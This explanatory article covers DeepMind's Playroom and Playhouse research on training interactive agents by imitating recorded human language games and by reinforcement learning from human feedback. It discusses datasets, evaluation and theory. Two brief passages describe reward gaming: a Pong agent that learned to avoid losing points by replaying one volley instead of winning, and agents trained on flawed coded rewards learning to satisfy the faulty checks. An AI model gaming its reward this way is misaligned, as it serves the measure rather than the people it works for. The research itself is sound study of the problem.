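# Imitation and human-feedback training of interactive agents in DeepMind's Playroom

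## The simulated house, its two players and the four papers

Between December 2020 and November 2022, a team at DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, trained computer programs to follow everyday requests and answer questions inside a simulated house. A person typed something like "Bring me two tissue rolls", and the program steered a virtual robot through the rooms to fetch them. Researchers call a program that takes in observations and chooses actions an agent. The project's main agents learned by copying recordings of people doing such tasks for one another, and from 2022 they also learned from people's judgements of agents at work. They never trained on a score that researchers had written in code.

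### A house that changes with every episode

The team chose a simulation because it combines sight, movement and language in one problem and avoids the trouble of robot hardware, as they explained in the project's first paper, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). In a blog post with the same title, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) compared the simulated world to the wind tunnel engineers use to test aircraft.

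The house runs on Unity, a commercial game engine. Ward, Bolt and colleagues (2020), in *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*, described the software that DeepMind added to turn Unity scenes into training environments. An agent connects to the running simulation and controls an avatar. The avatar's sensors send the agent observations, such as camera images, and its actuators accept the agent's actions, such as a step forward. Several agents can connect to one simulation at once, which a house with two players requires. A component called the Task controls when an episode (one self-contained run of the simulation) begins and ends, and issues a score at every step. The Task is separate from the scenery, so researchers can set different tasks in the same rooms.

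In 2020 the house was a single L-shaped room, which the team named the Playroom. Its two longest walls measured between 6 and 10 metres each, and no part of it was narrower than 4 metres. The bend hid part of the room from some positions. At the start of every episode, the software generated a new room, choosing its dimensions, the positions of the doors and windows, up to eight wall shelves, and two to four pieces of furniture to stand against the walls. It then scattered two to six small objects on the floor and two to six on top of the furniture.

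The objects are drawn from 23 kinds of small object (such as a rubber duck, a teddy, a mug, a helicopter and a toy robot) and ten kinds of furniture, including a bed, a wardrobe and a storage box. Each object gets one of ten colours and one of three sizes, which makes 690 versions of the small objects alone. An agent therefore cannot succeed by memorising a layout. "Lift the red boat" may be trivial in one episode, ambiguous in another because there are two red boats, and impossible in a third.

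The Playhouse replaced the single room in 2021. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes it as a randomised set of adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, again full of toys and household goods. The maximum episode length rose from two minutes to five. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) prints 162 test instructions exactly as people typed them, including "Bring me eatables from pantry room" and "Find white colored robot in this house and go near to it". With several rooms, the thing a person asks for is often out of sight when the request arrives, so an agent has to search for it and sometimes carry it back to a room it has left.

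Although the house is varied, the team acknowledged in 2021 that its agents faced much simpler control and perception problems than a physical robot would.

### The setter and the solver

Two players share the house. The setter gives an instruction or asks a question, and the solver carries it out or answers. The team called one such exchange a language game. In most games the setter starts from a short on-screen prompt and turns it into a request that suits the room. The solver cannot see the prompt and relies only on the setter's typed words and its own view of the room.

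A person or an agent can play either role. When two people play, agents can learn from the recording. When a person sets and an agent solves, the person can judge the agent's work. The team also let two agents play together, and it replayed a human setter's recorded movements and words while an agent acted freely as solver. Most of the project's effort went into the solver, because a useful assistant has to do what people ask.

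Both players see the house from their avatar's viewpoint. An agent receives a colour image 96 pixels wide and 72 high, which has one three-hundredth as many pixels as a full-HD screen. When an object is within the avatar's grasp, a box appears around it in the image. The experiments have no sound, and the players communicate by text through a chat window. A setter agent also receives its prompt as text.

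The agents' actions correspond to a keyboard and mouse. In the Playroom, an agent could turn its gaze, walk in eight directions, grab or drop an object, and type words. It chose its actions 15 times a second and could always choose to do nothing. The Playhouse agents could also rotate, push or pull an object they were holding. There is no single command for "fetch", so an agent must combine hundreds of small movements to do it. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, a later agent with a similar interface. It takes in images and written instructions and outputs keyboard and mouse actions, across research environments and commercial video games.

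### One episode: the white robot

In one episode from the 2020 paper, a single trained agent played both roles. The setter received the prompt "Ask the other player to position something relative to something else." The setter looked around the room and typed "take the white robot and place it on the bed".

The solver had nothing to do until the sentence arrived. The sentence then stayed among its inputs, alongside a stream of small images. The solver linked "white robot" to a patch of pixels, although the toy might at first have been out of view. It then walked to the toy, grabbed it, found the bed, and let go in the right place.

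The simulation did not signal when the task was complete. People could watch a recording, see that the robot was on the bed and mark the episode a success, and the team rated many of its agents' attempts this way.

### Policy, trajectory and reward

An agent's policy is the part of it that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far. In symbols, π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ) is the probability of taking action a at moment t after the observations o₀ to oₜ. A solver standing in front of the white robot might give "grab" a probability of 0.7 and "do nothing" most of the rest. The agent draws its action from these probabilities, so it may behave differently on two visits to the same room. The policy uses the whole history because a single image shows only part of the room. When the solver turns towards the bed, it can no longer see other parts of the room, and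 only a policy with memory can use what it saw there.

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of one player's observations o₀, …, o_T and actions a₀, …, a_T. The white robot episode contains two trajectories, because the setter and the solver had different views and moved differently. Imitation learning needs only trajectories, and it adjusts the policy until the actions that people took in them become probable.

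Reinforcement learning needs something else, a reward function, which is a rule that turns events into a number at each moment: a higher number for better events. The agent acts, the rewards come in, and the training procedure makes actions that led to more reward than expected more probable and the others less so. Hermann, Hill and other researchers had used this recipe in 3D worlds before the Playroom existed, and they stated the goal in its usual form: a policy that maximises the expected value of

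r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at moment t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The discount makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps contributes about 0.37.

The reward function for a board game is easy to write because the rules determine who has won. The same is true of the video games in which reinforcement learning had its best-known successes. In its 2022 blog post *Building interactive agents in video game worlds*, DeepMind gave the example of agents for the competitive strategy games StarCraft and Dota that trained on wins and losses calculated by computer code.

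### How earlier agents learned to follow instructions

Until then, agents that followed language in 3D worlds had mostly learned from rewards that researchers wrote in code. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues placed an agent in a room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction that fitted only one of them. The agent received a reward of 1 for selecting the right object and −1 for the wrong one. Harder versions used phrases, such as an instruction to pick the pink striped ladder when the other objects were a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), the agent was rewarded for bumping into the object that a single word named. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (2022) used the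 same kind of training in the Playroom itself. Researchers hid a teddy bear and a rubber duck in a version of the house with three to five rooms, told the agent to find one of them, and gave it a reward of 1 when it paused in front of the right toy.

These rewards work because the same software writes the instruction and checks the result. When it generates the words "pink striped ladder", it already has a record of which object counts. It has no such record when people type whatever they like. The team's example in 2022 was a request to set a cup down near someone. A reward function for it would have to recognise every way of phrasing the request and every acceptable way of fulfilling it, ignore the colour of the cup, and set a distance that counts as "near". A programmer could write a passable check for the white robot on the bed, since the simulator stores the positions of both objects,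 but writing one check per sentence would cover few of the instructions that hundreds of people invent.

The two approaches differ partly in ambition, and some of the same people worked on both. Felix Hill, who co-wrote the 2017 work on grounded language, later helped lead the building of the Playroom.

### The four papers

Greg Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap led the effort on all four papers. The papers list contributors alphabetically, so citations begin with Josh Abramson's name. The group called itself the Interactive Agents Group in 2020 and the Interactive Agents Team afterwards.

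*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (December 2020) introduced the Playroom, the language games, and agents that learned mostly by copying people. The best agents also received a reward when a second network classified their behaviour as human.

In December 2021 the team published *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, which moved the work to the Playhouse and presented MIA, the Multimodal Interactive Agent. The training was simpler and used no reinforcement learning. MIA copied recorded human actions and learned to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. The team also stopped using information taken directly from the simulator, such as a list of the objects in view, which had helped to train the 2020 agents but would not be available from a camera in a real house.

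By May 2022 the team had many variants of MIA to compare, and live sessions with people were slow and costly. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, published that month, introduced the Standardised Test Suite, a fixed set of recorded situations that each agent must continue on its own. People then rate videos of the results. The team noted that its environment, data and rating tools were not open to outside researchers, so other laboratories could use the method but not rerun the experiments.

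The team returned to reinforcement learning in November 2022 with *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People watched recordings and marked the moments at which a solver made progress or a mistake. The team trained a network, the reward model, on those marks and used its output as the reward, which nobody had been able to write by hand. The agent started from a policy trained by imitation and kept training on human recordings during reinforcement learning.

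## Why imitation came before human feedback

The team planned from the start to use imitation first and human judgements later. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the team reasoned that no program could score an agent on the things people ask for in the Playroom, but that people could. However, human judgements would teach almost nothing to an agent that nearly always fails. The agent first had to become fairly good some other way, and the team chose imitation.

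### The trouble with coded rewards

The team wanted agents that people find useful, but nobody can define "useful" precisely enough to program. The team gave "near" as an example of a simpler word that raters can disagree about. When several people rated the same recording of a human solver, 87.6% of the individual verdicts agreed with the majority, though the team did not separate disagreements over wording from carelessness.

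DeepMind also had direct experience with coded checks because it had written some as tests. In these scripted probe tasks, software issues a templated instruction, such as "Pick up the X", and code checks whether the player succeeded. Although the tasks were elementary, people who played them without seeing their scores did well but not perfectly. Their sense of when a task was finished did not always match the coded check.

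*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives more examples. A check on a question about colour has to allow for "blue", "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue". A check on lifting needs a minimum height, and a height that suits a duck may not suit a table. When the team later corrected its check for counting, the scores changed by up to 30%. An error like this makes a test score misleading, but if the check were used as a reward, the agent would learn to satisfy the faulty check. The team's 2022 experiments supported this, as agents trained on coded rewards did well on the coded tasks but badly with people.

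### How much a yes or no can reveal

Suppose, then, that people do the judging, and take the easiest case, in which success and failure are never in doubt. The team's argument used a standard inequality from information theory. Let B be the agent's behaviour in an episode and Y the verdict on it. The information that the verdict carries about the behaviour is

I[B;Y] = H[Y] − H[Y|B] ≤ H[Y].

H[Y] is the entropy of the verdict, meaning how uncertain it is before it arrives, measured here in bits. H[Y|B] is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the behaviour, for instance because raters disagree. It cannot be negative, so a verdict never reveals more than its entropy. For an agent that succeeds with probability p,

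H[Y] = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater's verdict of success or failure carries only about 0.011 bits of information on average, because the verdict is almost always "failed". The average rises to 0.72 bits at a 20% success rate and peaks at 1 bit at 50%.

The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 also gets at most 0.011 bits per verdict. Raters judged human solvers successful about 93% of the time, so a verdict on a person gives at most 0.36 bits, half the maximum for an agent that succeeds one time in five. The bound is highest for agents with intermediate success rates, although the team contrasted an untrained agent with an already intelligent one.

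Waiting for a success also takes a lot of human time. The team estimated that if an agent succeeds once in 1,000 trials, a person needs to judge about 1,000 trials before seeing one that differs from the rest, and the data required grow in proportion to that wait. Playroom recordings lasted 55 seconds on average, so 1,000 episodes of that length would take about 15 hours to watch at normal speed. At a 20% success rate, about one episode in five is a success. The 1 in 1,000 rate was an illustration, and for the real tasks the team said only that an untrained agent's chance of success was "close to zero".

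A learning system can also choose which cases a person labels. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) analyses learning from good-or-bad verdicts when an algorithm picks the most informative cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels it needs is proportional to the length of an episode and to the square of a measure of how complicated the reward function may be. This bound does not depend on the agent's success rate. However, the theorem applies to an idealised setting in which the person labels individual actions and the true reward is either 0 or 1. Careful selection also needs informative cases to choose from, and an agent moving at random through the Playroom would probably provide few.

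### Ranking two failures

The entropy argument applies to judgments of success or failure. If a person instead says which of two failed attempts came closer, the answer can carry up to one bit of information, however bad both attempts were, because both answers can be equally likely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already trained agents from such comparisons, without demonstrations, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

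Their system showed a person two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. The person picked the better clip, declared a tie, or said that the two could not be compared. A neural network, the reward predictor r̂, learned to give each moment a number such that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 was

exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)),

where each sum runs over the moments of one clip. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward while new clips of the improving agent went to the raters. The first comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy. They made up a quarter of all comparisons in the robotics tasks, and there were 500 of them in each Atari game.

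On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

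Their result on the racing game Enduro is the most direct evidence against the Playroom argument. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so an algorithm learning from the game's own score learned little. The human raters favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better.

The Playroom team responded to this work in 2020. It accepted that comparisons could show an untrained agent how to improve, but it expected learning to stall on a plateau, an early stretch in which the agent keeps exploring without discernible improvement. It also expected that people would have to judge far more interactions before the agent became tolerable. In 2021 it argued, without giving a supporting experiment, that neither scores nor rankings were a feasible way to train a randomly behaving agent unless the interactions could take place at enormous scale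 and speed.

The reply is somewhat convincing because the tasks differ. When a robot is supposed to move right, one of two random clips will show it slightly further right, and a rater can see that at once. When an agent has been asked to put the white robot on the bed, a rater comparing two clips of it wandering around the room will usually call them a tie. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative only when they were not too common. They also trained a separate agent for each task, whereas a single Playroom agent had to handle all 320,144 different utterances that setters typed in the recordings.

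Judgements of an incompetent agent early in training also help little in judging a competent one later. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played the same volley over and over. The Playroom team took a similar view in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writing that a reward learned from people is reliable only for behaviour close to what they have judged.

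### The performance difference lemma

To explain why plateaus occur, the team turned to a result from the theory of reinforcement learning. The performance difference lemma gives the gap between an expert and an agent as

V^π* − V^π = Σₛ π*(s) Σₐ [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q^π(s,a).

Here π* is the expert's policy, which in the Playroom is a person's, and π is the agent's. V^π* and V^π are the average total rewards that the expert and the agent collect. A state s is a situation the player can be in, and a is an action. π*(s) measures how often the expert is in state s, while π*(a|s) and π(a|s) are the probabilities that the expert and the agent choose action a there. Q^π(s,a) is the expected reward if the player takes action a in state s and then follows the agent's policy. If π*(s) is a proportion of time and rewards are discounted, the right-hand side needs a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which *Neural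 PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) includes and the Playroom team left out. If π*(s) counts visits in an undiscounted episode, as in the example below, no factor is needed.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. At each step of an expert's episode, the advantage is how much better the expert's action was than the agent's average in that state. It equals the reward just received, plus the agent's value for the next state, minus its value for the current one. When the advantages are added up, the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the expert's total reward minus the agent's value at the start.

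The 2020 argument cites Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis for the lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists a 2002 paper by Kakade and John Langford among the first to state it. The lemma is still used. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) applies a version of it to multi-agent systems in which only one agent changes its policy.

To illustrate the lemma, suppose the instruction is "lift the duck" and there are two states, far from the duck and beside it. From far away, walking to the duck leads to the second state, and any other action ends the episode with no reward. Beside the duck, grabbing it gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives 0. The expert always chooses correctly. The agent chooses correctly one time in 100 in each state, so on average it succeeds once in 10,000 episodes.

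| State | Expert's visits per episode | Expert's minus agent's probability of the right action | Q^π of the right action | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the duck | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Beside the duck | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

Wrong actions have a Q-value of 0, so they add nothing. The contributions sum to 0.9999, which is the expert's 1 minus the agent's 0.0001.

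Almost the whole gap arises beside the duck, which the expert reaches in every episode and the agent reaches in only one of 100. The agent therefore gets hardly any feedback where it has most to learn. The Q-value of walking to the duck is also only 0.01, because the agent seldom acts correctly once there. If the agent instead copies the expert imperfectly, choosing correctly 90% of the time in both states, the first state contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the gap and the state beside the duck contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The gap falls to 0.19, and the agent succeeds in 81% of episodes.

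*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives two examples of how severe the problem can be. In one, an agent walks along a row of 50 states towards a goal at the right-hand end, and two of its three actions take it left. If it chooses actions at random, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then it has nothing to learn from. In the other, there are two states, and the agent initially spends 20% of its time in the second. What it learns in the first state leads it to visit the second less, until it spends as little as one ten-millionth of its time there and almost stops improving.

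The team concluded that an agent will perform below standard until it learns to behave well in "exactly the same distribution" of states that an expert visits, but the lemma does not support a claim that strong. If there are two equally good ways round the bed, an agent that always goes left can perform as well as an expert who always goes right, without ever learning the right-hand route. In the lemma's sum, the agent's deficit on that route is offset by its choice to go left at the start, which is the better choice given its skills. Matching the expert's actions everywhere is therefore sufficient to close the gap, but not necessary. Kakade and Langford themselves proposed another remedy, starting the agent in a wide spread of states so that it gains experience of places it would seldom reach alone. This is possible in principle in a simulator, but much harder with a physical robot.

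### The behavioural prior

If the agent's action probabilities equal the expert's in every state, each bracket in the lemma is zero, and so is the gap. This led the team to build a behavioural prior, a policy that responds roughly as people do across many situations and can be the starting point for further training. Recordings of people also offered far more to learn from than verdicts did. A verdict gives at most one bit for a whole episode, while an average Playroom recording has about 1,650 time steps, each showing what a person did, although people usually took no action.

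Imitation also came first for a practical reason. People soon tire of an agent that wanders about and ignores them, but the team expected them to keep interacting with one that showed some rudimentary intelligence, and so to keep teaching it.

The team acknowledged in 2020 that an agent trained by imitation copies people's flaws along with their skills. The recordings contain misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention, and the team expected to need human feedback to remove these from the agent's behaviour. They planned to use imitation to make the agent good enough for people to judge, then use those judgements to make it better than the recorded examples.

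The team tested some of this reasoning. The 2020 agent trained by copying alone succeeded in 20% of the episodes that raters watched, and the best agent, which had additional training signals, succeeded in 57%. A rater's verdict can provide up to 0.72 bits of information about an episode from the first agent and 0.99 bits about one from the second, so imitation did bring the agents into the range where feedback is informative. The claim that feedback would fail without imitation rested on theory. In the nearest experiment, an agent had the simple task of putting a named object on the bed, and its only reward came from a second network that tried to tell its behaviour from a person's. Without copying, the agent never improved on its initial random behaviour, but no person ranked its attempts, so the experiment did not test human feedback.

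The 2022 agent followed the recommended order of imitation before human feedback, and people judged 89% of its live interactions successful. This is strong evidence that the order works, but it doesn't show how well an agent trained from a random start on human comparisons would have done with the same amount of human time.

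## Language games: how the human recordings were made

Training by imitation requires examples, and in 2020 the team had none. Language model developers could gather text from the internet, but the team knew of no comparable public collection of people talking, moving around and handling objects together. So it hired people to play in its simulated house and recorded them. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's ideas about the usefulness of communication inspired the name "language games".

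### From a prompt to an instruction

In each 2020 game, the software generated a room and drew the setter's prompt at random from a list. In some games it also showed a modifier, an extra line about how to word the request. The setter walked around the room to see what was in it, then typed a request. The setter then watched the solver and pressed a key to end the episode when the solver had done the job or clearly failed. Otherwise the episode ended after two minutes.

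*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* explains modifiers using the prompt "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects" and the modifier "Try to refer to objects by color". Suppose the room has a pink toy train on the floor and a green one on a shelf. Given only the prompt, a setter might type "bring me a train", and either would do. The modifier makes "bring me the pink train" more likely, which requires the solver to tell the two apart. The solver finds the pink train, carries it to the setter and lets go. In another room, the same prompt and modifier might lead to a request for two white mugs. This pairing may have been rare, since the paper's appendix lists 14,314 episodes for the "bring" prompt, none of them with a modifier.

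Setters took 26 seconds on average to produce a request, and solvers took 28 seconds to carry it out, so solvers spent nearly half of a typical recording waiting for the request.

The team reported 24 base prompts and up to ten modifiers, and the appendix gives 17 of the prompts in full. Most call for an action, such as lifting something, putting three or more objects in a row, or pushing one object with another. The rest call for an answer about an object's colour or location, the number of objects, or what the solver is looking at. The modifiers suggest kinds of words to use, including shape words such as "pointy", negations such as "not", and quantifiers such as "most". One modifier, for the prompt to send the solver somewhere, bans the words "bed", "door" and "window", presumably because setters would otherwise keep using the same landmarks. The team found that modifiers made the setters'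 language more diverse, especially in how they described objects, but gave no figures for the effect.

### Between free play and fixed scripts

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives three reasons for not letting people do whatever they liked in the house. Adults have years of experience and complicated intentions, so they take simple abilities for granted when they play freely, but an agent that hasn't yet learned what a duck looks like needs to see those abilities in use. People may also settle into a few favourite activities. Finally, unsupervised play might introduce undesirable biases into the recordings.

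The alternative was to write the instructions in advance and have people carry them out. This would have required researchers to foresee every kind of request worth learning, with all the vagueness and dependence on context of real requests, which the team considered impossible.

The researchers used prompts to decide which kinds of request to record and how often, while the setters chose the wording and adapted each request to the room. The 2020 counts reflect this control. The prompt to lift something has about six times as many episodes as the prompt to bring something, and questions about colour account for 78,539 episodes. Most pairings of a prompt with a modifier have close to 6,000 episodes each, which free play would be unlikely to have produced.

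However, a list of prompts also limits what an agent can learn by copying. The 2021 recordings contain hundreds of thousands of different instructions, but none told the solver to "clear" a table or shelf, meaning to take everything off it. The team had to record new episodes to teach that verb.

Free-form instructions gave setters somewhat more freedom. In 2020 the team recorded a small fraction of its data as unprompted play, and one of its prompts told the setter to ask for an activity of their own choice. For the Playhouse in 2021, the team made free-form instructions a standard part of the games. One setter told the solver to pick any object and use it to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled towards the clock. Setters still had to use their best judgement to keep their requests similar to the prompted ones, and the team called for close monitoring in case ethical concerns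 arose.

Longer episodes also let one request build on another. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) includes an example from the Playhouse. The setter had the solver put a television on a ledge and place two chairs facing it, then typed "Come beside me let's watch tv for some time" and asked what the solver could see on the screen. The solver replied, "Trees and pond".

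By 2022, when people were setting tasks for agents as well as for one another, the list had grown to 25 prompts, 15 for actions and 10 for questions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints all of them, including one to ask "any question about the room".

### The two datasets

| | Playroom, 2020 | Playhouse, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 610,608 (549,468 for training) | 310,075 (275,676 for training) |
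| Episode length | up to 2 minutes, 55 seconds on average | 5 minutes |
| Total play time | about 1.06 years | 2.94 years |
| Source of instructions | 24 base prompts, with modifiers | prompts and free-form instructions |
| Different setter utterances | 320,144 | 778,808 |
| Average length of a setter's utterance | 7.5 words | 7.9 words |
| Average length of a solver's utterance | 4.1 words | 2.1 words |
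| Vocabulary of the agents | about 550 words | 4,000 word pieces |
| Share of time idle | high, but shown only in a chart | 69% on average |

The Playroom's total play time in the table is the number of episodes multiplied by their average length. The team's own published totals differ. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives approximately two years, which it compares with the time a child needs to become fluent in speech, while the blog post of the same title gives more than a year. The larger figure probably counts the two players' time separately. The Playhouse's 2.94 years match 310,075 five-minute episodes, each counted once, so on the same basis the Playhouse dataset is nearly three times the size of the Playroom's. The size mattered because the team's agents improved as their training data grew.

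The Playhouse recordings contain more than twice as many different instructions as the Playroom recordings because people played for more hours. Setters invented about 30 new instructions per hour of play in the Playhouse, compared with about 34 in the Playroom. In the Playhouse, they gave an average of four instructions per episode.

The team counted its 320,144 different utterances as 320,144 different tasks, but utterances and tasks don't correspond one to one. "Lift the red plane" and "pick up the red plane" are different utterances but the same task. A single sentence can also call for quite different behaviour depending on whether the plane is at the solver's feet or on a high shelf around the corner. The count is better evidence of how many ways people phrase requests than of how many skills the recordings demonstrate.

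Players could type anything, but the 2020 agents could handle only about 550 words. To choose them, the team corrected typing errors in a sample of the players' language, kept the 500 most frequent words and added the words that its own tests used. It replaced any other word with a listed word of similar spelling or, if none was close enough, with a marker for "unknown". Some of the variety in the players' language therefore never reached the 2020 agents. MIA, the 2021 agent, used 4,000 word pieces, which it could combine to form less common words.

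Players in the Playhouse were idle 69% of the time on average, with an interquartile range of 50% to 91%. Some of this was the solver waiting while the setter explored and typed. People also paused to look and think, and the recordings captured many moments between key presses because they sampled actions many times a second. An agent that copied the most common choice at every moment would stand still, so the team had to treat idle moments specially in training.

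### The object next to the magenta table

In some games, the setter's instruction was ambiguous. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes an episode in which the setter was prompted to ask the other player to lift something. The setter looked at a red toy aeroplane on the floor and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver walked to the table and lifted a blue keyboard near it. The setter had presumably meant the aeroplane, which was also beside the table.

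The team counted the episode as a success, which is reasonable because the solver followed the instruction as worded. A coded check based on the setter's intention would have marked the solver wrong.

The recording that an imitating agent learns from contains the sentence, the solver's view and the solver's movements, but no statement of what the setter had in mind. Training on this episode makes the agent more likely to lift the keyboard. It would have made lifting the aeroplane more likely if another solver had chosen that. Over many such episodes, an agent can learn the range of ways people understand a vague phrase, which is useful when several interpretations are acceptable but less useful when the person needs the aeroplane. A solver could then ask which object the setter meant, but asking takes time and is unnecessary when a guess is acceptable.

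The modifiers may have made such episodes more common. One modifier encouraged setters to refer to objects by location, which leads to phrases like "the object next to the magenta table." Naming the plane would have removed the ambiguity. The team wanted setters to vary their descriptions, and some of those descriptions were bound to fit more than one object.

### What the recordings leave out

The team sorted possible interactions into four types: instruction-following, question and answer, play, and dialogue. In 2020 it worked only on instructions and questions. Each game had one request and a two-minute limit, so players had little opportunity to negotiate, change their minds or refer back to earlier actions. The Playhouse episodes had several requests in a row, which allowed some of this.

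Solvers said little in either dataset. The 610,608 Playroom episodes contain only 26,023 different solver utterances. In the Playhouse, the average solver utterance was about two words long, and three-quarters had no more than two. Solvers didn't need to speak to carry out an instruction such as lifting a duck, and they could usually answer a question with "yes", "blue" or "three". The recordings therefore give an agent thousands of hours of movement to copy but little conversation. This limits their use for training an assistant that should explain problems or ask about unclear requests, although MIA did sometimes ask clarifying questions.

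The setters were also cooperative. The team noted that the people who later tested MIA did not search for failures or try to coax the agent into bad behaviour, and that they acted much as they had when playing with other people. The setters' requests usually suited the room. In recordings held back from training, 87% of the coloured objects that setters mentioned were present, and the true share was probably higher because the automatic check missed some colour words. Solvers therefore had few chances to show what to do when a request makes no sense, and presumably fewer still to show how to refuse a harmful one.

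The games also differ from the assistance that the team hoped to build. A setter asks for a mug only to satisfy the prompt, and can end the episode as soon as the solver has roughly complied. A person asking a robot for a mug at home might care which mug it is, whether it is clean, and what the robot knocks over on the way. The recordings show how people respond to instructions, but rarely how they respond when a poor job would inconvenience the person asking.

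### The players and access to the data

The team recruited players through Google's internal labelling platform, which hires contractors for such tasks. Players received consent forms under DeepMind's review process for research on human subjects and earned a fixed hourly rate. The appendix to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes these arrangements briefly, but doesn't report how many players there were, their ages or their first languages. First languages matter for a dataset about how people phrase requests.

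According to the appendix, the organisers began each session by randomly splitting the players into two equal groups, which sat apart so that nobody could see a partner's screen or talk outside the game. They paired each player with someone from the other group without revealing who it was. Partners swapped the roles of setter and solver every 30 minutes, so everyone spent equal time in both. The organisers reshuffled the pairs every hour, which gave each pair little time to develop private habits that an agent might have copied.

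The team also recorded people playing with agents. By November 2022, the project had collected more than 25 years of real-time interaction with hundreds of participants, according to DeepMind.

Outside researchers had no access to the recordings, so the known reuse involved people who had helped make them. Yan, Carnevale and colleagues trained on about two billion image frames from the Playhouse games for *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition* (2022). Their team included Josh Abramson, Timothy Lillicrap and Greg Wayne, who were among the dataset's creators. They wrote that the creators had consented to their access and confirmed that the data held no personally identifiable information. *Playroom* (Kabra, Zoran and colleagues, 2024) lists a Unity environment of the same name that its makers released under an open licence. The entry describes software for object-centred tasks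 and does not mention the language games.

Large datasets of people acting together are still uncommon. *PLAICraft* (2025) attributes slow progress on agents of this kind partly to the lack of such data, and presents over 10,000 hours of multiplayer Minecraft recordings. The Playhouse dataset is more than twice as long, at about 25,800 hours. But PLAICraft recorded more than 10,000 players, who spoke through microphones, while the Playhouse players could only type in a chat window.

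## How success was judged without a scoring program

The recordings contain no scores. When a solver lifts a blue keyboard, nothing in the data marks the lift as right or wrong, and an agent that lifts a keyboard in a new room is not scored either. The team still had to compare agents constantly, because every change to a network or training method produced another agent.

The team treated live sessions with people as the final test because it wanted agents that people could work with. These sessions were too slow for daily use, so it based most decisions on faster substitutes.

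### Predicting what a person did next

Prediction loss takes the least effort of the measures, because it needs no human time once the recordings exist. The team held back about a tenth of its episodes from training, 61,140 in the Playroom and 34,399 in the Playhouse. The software feeds the agent the images and words that a human player received in one of these episodes, and at each moment it records the probability the agent gives to the action the person took. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), so lower is better. For example, −ln(probability) is 0.69 for an action given a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one given 0.01.

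Agents that predicted human movements more accurately were not always more capable. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, agents trained both to copy people and to earn a reward for passing as human predicted held-out human movements worse than agents trained without that reward. But they did better on scripted tests, and raters judged the best of them successful almost three times as often as the agent trained only by copying.

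Two weaknesses of the measure help to explain this. Most moments in a recording are pauses, and success often depends on a few moments, such as when the solver grabs a toy. Grabbing the wrong toy ruins the episode but hardly changes an average over 1,650 time steps. The test also keeps the agent on the path a person took. When the agent acts for itself, its small errors lead it into positions that no person in the recordings occupied, and the loss doesn't measure what it does there.

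Held-out loss was also a poor guide to the performance of MIA, the 2021 agent. Developers commonly stop training when this loss reaches its lowest point, because a network that trains for longer starts to memorise its examples. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* compared this rule with longer training. Agents that stopped at the lowest loss always did worse, both on coded tests and with people. Larger networks had much the same held-out loss as smaller ones, but people rated them clearly higher. MIA's total loss also combined separate losses for movement, language and matching images to words. The language and matching losses had begun to show overfitting while the movement loss was still flat, so the total hid how each skill was changing.

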